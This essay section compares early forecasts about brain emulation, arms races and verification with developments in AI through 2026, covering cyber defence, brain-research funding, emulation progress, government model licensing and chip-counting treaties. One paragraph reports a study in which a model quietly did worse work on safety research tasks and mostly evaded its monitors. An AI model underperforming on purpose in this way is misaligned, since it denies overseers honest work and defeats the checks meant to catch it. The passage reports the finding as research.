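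*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine lasting advantages for defenders and nine for attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, design their own networks and can monitor them. An attack takes time and must get through every layer of defence. But attackers choose the target, the moment and the goal, and they need to succeed only once. Defenders also have to keep their systems working reliably while protecting them, and they face more bureaucracy.

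The list of advantages is more useful for asking which would remain after emulation is developed than for counting, since they are not equally important. Defenders might no longer outnumber attackers if one skilled intruder could copy himself onto every machine he captured. An attack that takes a human team a month would take six days if the team were emulated at five times human speed. Defenders would still be able to design the network and restore saved copies after an attack. They might also have less bureaucracy if copies of one trusted person staffed the whole security department.

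Experience with AI has been moderately encouraging. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested the hacking abilities of advanced models, argued in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it can find and fix enormous numbers of software faults. The "cyber Pearl Harbor" that people have predicted since the early 2000s has not happened, though he considered whether swarms of hacking agents might cause it.

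Mass repair especially helps open-source code, because anyone can use an AI to search a public program for faults and report them, whereas only the owner of a secret program can search it properly. Attackers can search the public program too, so the benefit depends on whether defenders install the repairs before attackers exploit the faults. Repairing software also does little about the old components and leaky chips that worried Eckersley.

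Saxe also expected states to take open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and train them further into cyber weapons worth billions of dollars. Developers may have released such a model to keep power from being concentrated in a few companies, but a state with enough money can still turn it into something ordinary users could never build. Openly publishing an emulation program could also help some states more than others, because every government would receive the same code but only some would have thousands of trained intruders to emulate and the data centres to run the emulations.

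He compared the security culture at leading AI laboratories, where people race to ship products, to that of a "grad student lab". Eckersley had similarly observed in 2015 that AI researchers had incentives to be first to solve a problem and not to work on security. An emulation project in a race would probably hire similar people and put them under similar pressure. Even if defenders generally have the advantage, such a project might not take the time to use it, and its first emulation could be stolen before anyone had decided whether to publish the code.

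## 2014 to 2026: How the forecasts compare with the AI race that followed

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought this small group's ideas to a general audience. It covers emulation, arms races and international projects, and gives a new reason to doubt that people would be safer if emulation came before AI.

### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Bostrom thought that fully developed AI would be more powerful than any copy of a human brain, so somebody would still build it after emulation arrived. A world that reached emulation first would therefore have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and then to AI, instead of just the one to AI.

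Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulation carries a 10 per cent risk. If emulations then help to cut the risk from AI to 12 per cent, the total risk is still 20.8 per cent, because the 12 per cent applies to the 90 per cent of cases in which people survive emulation. Developing emulation first would reduce the total risk only if it brought the later risk from AI below about 11 per cent.

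Like Salamon, Bostrom expected fast and numerous emulations to make AI safer. His figures were even more optimistic than hers. At 100,000 times human speed, a six-month lead would give emulated researchers 50,000 subjective years to work. But the owners of emulations might race one another to build AI, and he found it very unclear whether it would be safer overall for emulation or AI to come first.

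*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of this part of the book, lists the views that would make promoting emulation attractive. They include pessimism about people's ability to control AI, little worry about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and a belief that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. Few people would hold all of these views. The summary also says that preserving a person's values may take a more faithful copy than producing an emulation that can do useful work. A developer with a rival close behind might therefore start using a less faithful copy.

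The same year, in an article for The Conversation titled *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom agreed with the 2011 workshop that neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation. He thought improving human intelligence first was perhaps the most attractive path.

### Bostrom on races and joint projects

Bostrom pointed out that fear of a rival is enough to start a race. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. He also feared that a state falling behind might attack the leading state's project, and that the leading state might strike first to prevent this.

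In his book, he overstates the result of the 2013 race model when he summarizes it as showing that more information about the teams always makes the race more dangerous. In the earlier example of two teams with μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 56 to 42 per cent when private knowledge of capabilities becomes public.

He favoured broad collaboration, which would reduce haste and spread the benefits more widely. Every country could sponsor a project that employed very few scientists, perhaps isolated from the rest of the world to prevent leaks. Choosing when to start would be difficult. Every country has a selfish reason to agree to share while nobody knows who will win, but at that stage few governments take the technology seriously, and a joint project might only speed up its development.

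Bostrom therefore suggested starting with a moral norm, the "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and according to widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could apply it by promising to give away profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. Such promises would cost almost nothing to make, so rivals might not trust them. Bostrom recalled that when Ronald Reagan offered in 1986 to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, since the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

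### Military money in brain research

A year before the book appeared, the United States and the European Union each announced a large programme of brain research. Both programmes funded work that emulation would need, although neither aimed to copy a person, and they took opposite approaches to military funding.

The American programme, the BRAIN Initiative, began with about $100 million for 2014, nearly half of it from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The White House's *Fact Sheet* lists $50 million from DARPA, $40 million from the National Institutes of Health and $20 million from the National Science Foundation. The request for 2015 raised DARPA's share to $80 million and the National Institutes of Health's to $100 million, according to Live Science's *President's Budget Would Double Funding for BRAIN Initiative*.

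DARPA wanted better ways to record brain activity and to treat soldiers with brain injuries, post-traumatic stress and memory loss. In DARPA's *Better Understanding of Human Brain Supports National Security* (2013), its director, Arati Prabhakar, added that the research could inspire "a new generation of information processing systems". Such systems would be close to the neuromorphic AI that Salamon had worried about, and a military agency was funding the research. DARPA described its plans openly and promised to consult experts on the social questions, but it did not announce any limits on military use.

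The Human Brain Project, by contrast, could spend its European research money only on work with "an exclusive focus on civil applications". It received about €400 million from the EU between 2013 and 2023 and involved more than 500 scientists and engineers. Ulnicane (2020) explains in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* that the rule had large gaps. Military partners could take part, and researchers could develop technology that armed forces would also find useful, as long as the research itself had a civilian aim. A laboratory might also receive money from the EU's newer defence fund, and would then have to keep the two kinds of work apart. Ulnicane, who co-chaired the project's working group on the subject, wrote that the EU had neither a law nor a voluntary code specifically for neuroscience.

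The project's own ethics group thought the rule was not enough. In an opinion published in December 2018, it recommended stronger oversight of military and intelligence uses and said open science made the applications of brain research hard to manage, as Research Professional News reported. The project then set up a working group to evaluate its research, according to the Danish Board of Technology Foundation's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*.

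*The Limits of Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a funder can forbid work intended for military use but can hardly stop others from using the results that way later. The article proposes that regulators look for particular harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and war, regardless of who funded the research. It gives the example of brain mapping, which may lead to brain-like computers and better algorithms that could improve surveillance and the targeting of autonomous weapons.

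This also complicates Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness. Although secure computers would protect the emulations, a defence ministry could still read the published neuroscience and build its own emulations.

### Where emulation stands

In May 2023, Sandberg and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, invited thirty researchers to a two-day workshop near Oxford. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) explains that many people now expected human-level AI sooner, and some wondered whether a determined effort could produce emulation soon enough to make AI safer. Estimates varied widely. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, whereas a project to model the brain's non-neuronal cells expected to need fifty years to finish.

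The participants voted for the most promising projects, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. In 2008, Miller had imagined governments spending trillions. Some of the earlier worries remained. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI safety, wanted researchers to consider keeping technical insights confidential, and the participants still disagreed about whether the neuroscience would help AI developers more than it helped safety.

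Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single cells. Emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

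Much of the expense of mapping a brain comes from correcting the software that traces the neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, for mapping a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, but human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better AI could therefore remove most of the cost, but the scanning would still be hard to hide. A human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, so scanning one would take 10,000 of the same microscopes ten years. Even a much faster method suggested at the 2023 workshop would need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that usually fills a large building.

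In 2026 researchers completed a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain over 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Programmers soon made demonstrations in which it appeared to play computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most did not show a complete path from the senses to movement. The program that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained so heavily on one track that it could not cope with others, and it made little use of what the fly would have seen.

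In March, the San Francisco company Eon Systems made a more serious attempt. It connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), each model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when they pass a threshold, but the connections never change. The simulated fly therefore cannot form a memory. Most of the economic and military forecasts about emulation assume that an emulated engineer could learn a new job, which would be impossible with the same limitation.

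The largest simulation is much further from copying any individual's brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which shows regions and bundles of fibres but not individual synapses. To save memory, the program regenerates many of its synapses by a fixed rule whenever it needs them.

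The simulation provides a check on the 2008 roadmap's computing forecast. LineShine can perform about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the roadmap's lowest estimate for a human emulation. On the roadmap's faster trend, a million dollars would have bought 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2019, but in 2026 that price would not buy even a large fraction of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. Feng and colleagues also achieved only about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the nodes they used, because much of the work in a brain simulation is moving signals and looking up connections. Counting only arithmetic operations therefore understated the difficulty of the hardware problem.

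No law or treaty appears to have been written for brain emulation. The treaties most relevant to neuroscience, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, concern biological agents and chemicals, not software copies of brains. Participants in the 2023 workshop saw a need for standards on recognising and respecting the sentience of emulations, but nobody has agreed on any.

### Companies lead, but governments have intervened

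Some of the early forecasts covered any machine as capable as a person, so the AI race of the 2020s is a partial test of them. Shulman expected governments to take over a technology this important, and Bostrom thought they might promptly nationalise any project that showed enough progress. So far governments have done neither, and in December 2026 private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the strongest publicly available models.

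Governments have nevertheless begun to decide when companies may release AI models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how this happened in the United States. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request.

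Shulman was therefore roughly right about the kind of legal power a government would use, but so far wrong about what it would do with that power. The government delayed the companies' products but left the companies in charge of making them. Bostrom's forecast may still come true, since he expected nationalisation once leaders believed that superintelligence was close.

The cost of the race has also changed who can take part. McGinnis thought people could do AI research in a garage, and Hanson doubted anyone could persuade an investor with a trillion dollars to fund an uncertain emulation project. The total in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) combines the future spending commitments of five companies and includes some items unrelated to AI. These companies had an advantage over Hanson's imaginary project because they could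 sell weaker AI while they worked on stronger AI.

### Secrecy and the size of leads

Hanson predicted that a leading firm would soon start selling, whereas Shulman thought it would keep the technology to itself. Hanson's forecast has been more accurate on this point. AI companies sell their models to the public and announce their data centres, and the sales help to pay for more computers.

Shulman's forecast has become more relevant as models have improved. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The reason was reportedly danger rather than a plan to get ahead, but rivals would still have to guess how far behind they were, and Shulman's worry about a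 leader using its best researchers in private would still apply.

Leads in AI have been short. The best Chinese models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best American ones. This fits Hanson's guess that the leader in emulation would not be much more than a year ahead. But Shulman and Armstrong thought that even a few months could be decisive if AI greatly accelerated research.

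It is not clear that this acceleration has begun. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). Until someone can better measure how much AI speeds up its own development, the short leads of 2026 do not settle the argument between Hanson and Shulman.

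### Has the race made developers less careful?

This was the central prediction of the 2013 model, and it is the hardest to check, because nobody can see how careful the same companies would have been without competitors. Some decisions fit the prediction. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics cited this in a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). Under the model, a promise to stop alone would be the hardest for a competitor to keep. Decisions to hold back powerful AI models, however, cost companies sales, so competition has evidently not removed all caution.

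There is better evidence for another of Shulman and Armstrong's warnings, that a system might pass its safety tests and still behave badly. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when researchers described the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when they described it as making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, so it is not evidence of a plan to seize power. But it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes, as Shulman and Armstrong did, that early AI systems will help enforce safety rules on later ones.

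### Counting chips instead of watching scientists

Shulman and Armstrong wrote in 2011 that verification would be extremely intrusive, but they did not foresee how much computing the most advanced systems would use. Training these systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are difficult to conceal. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated from outside that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

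The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, based its 2025 treaty proposal on this. The institute had earlier worked mostly on how to build safe AI. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so. The parties would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model, track AI chips, check what the chips were doing, and ban some research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

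Inspectors can count chips fairly easily by sampling. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. It is harder to find out what the remaining chips are being used for. Inspectors might require the owner to keep records of a calculation and then repeat randomly chosen parts of it, but the owner would worry about exposing its methods. Neither check would detect unregistered chips, and better training methods could let a cheat do more with fewer chips.

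Research is still difficult to inspect, so the 2011 forecast remains partly right. If an agreement restricts computing power but not research, its limits will have to keep falling as methods improve, until they apply to machines that many ordinary organisations own.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that their suggested measure was perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. The proposal resembles the controlled development that Shulman and Armstrong recommended to states, except that companies would make the agreement and it does not start with a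 plan for sharing the benefits.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but criticised the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic (December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. Companies under such a limit would also rely more on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful results. Nuclear agreements have had a similar problem. After the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, both put more warheads on each missile.

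As of early December, the companies had a proposal and an offer to work on it, but no agreement. Neither addresses what would happen if a company secretly exceeded a limit with a model it never released, which is the case that most needs verification.

### Emulation forecasts that nobody can test yet

The AI race provides little evidence about the forecasts that depend on copying people. Language models run in many copies, but they are not copies of people whose histories, families, former employers and loyalties a developer could investigate. Their behaviour cannot show whether copies of one officer would stay loyal, whether inspectors would accept having their memories erased, or whether psychologists could predict how an emulated person would behave. Hanson's forecast of a competitive market for emulated workers is also untested.

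Shulman thought in 2011 that emulation would probably not come first, and he now looks right. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, and fruit fly research up to 2026 does not suggest that it will arrive sooner. The fear that brain research would lead to neuromorphic AI before emulation has not come true so far. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, modern AI differs fundamentally from brains, and the leading AI companies did not gain their lead by mapping one.

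If emulation arrives after AI, it may be able to run on computers already built for AI. This would be the hardware surplus that Sandberg and Shulman warned about in 2010, though the owners might prefer to use the machines for AI. A register of AI chips would also help inspectors find a large emulation project. But a treaty that limited only AI training would not clearly forbid running a scanned brain, because the brain would have learned before it was scanned.

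AI may also do much of the work of building the emulations. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which simulates a fly's nervous system, credits Anthropic's Claude models in its acknowledgements with writing portions of the code. Salamon had hoped that emulations would help make AI safe. But if AI designs the scanners, traces the neurons and writes the software, people will have to decide whether they can trust it before they have any emulations to help them check.
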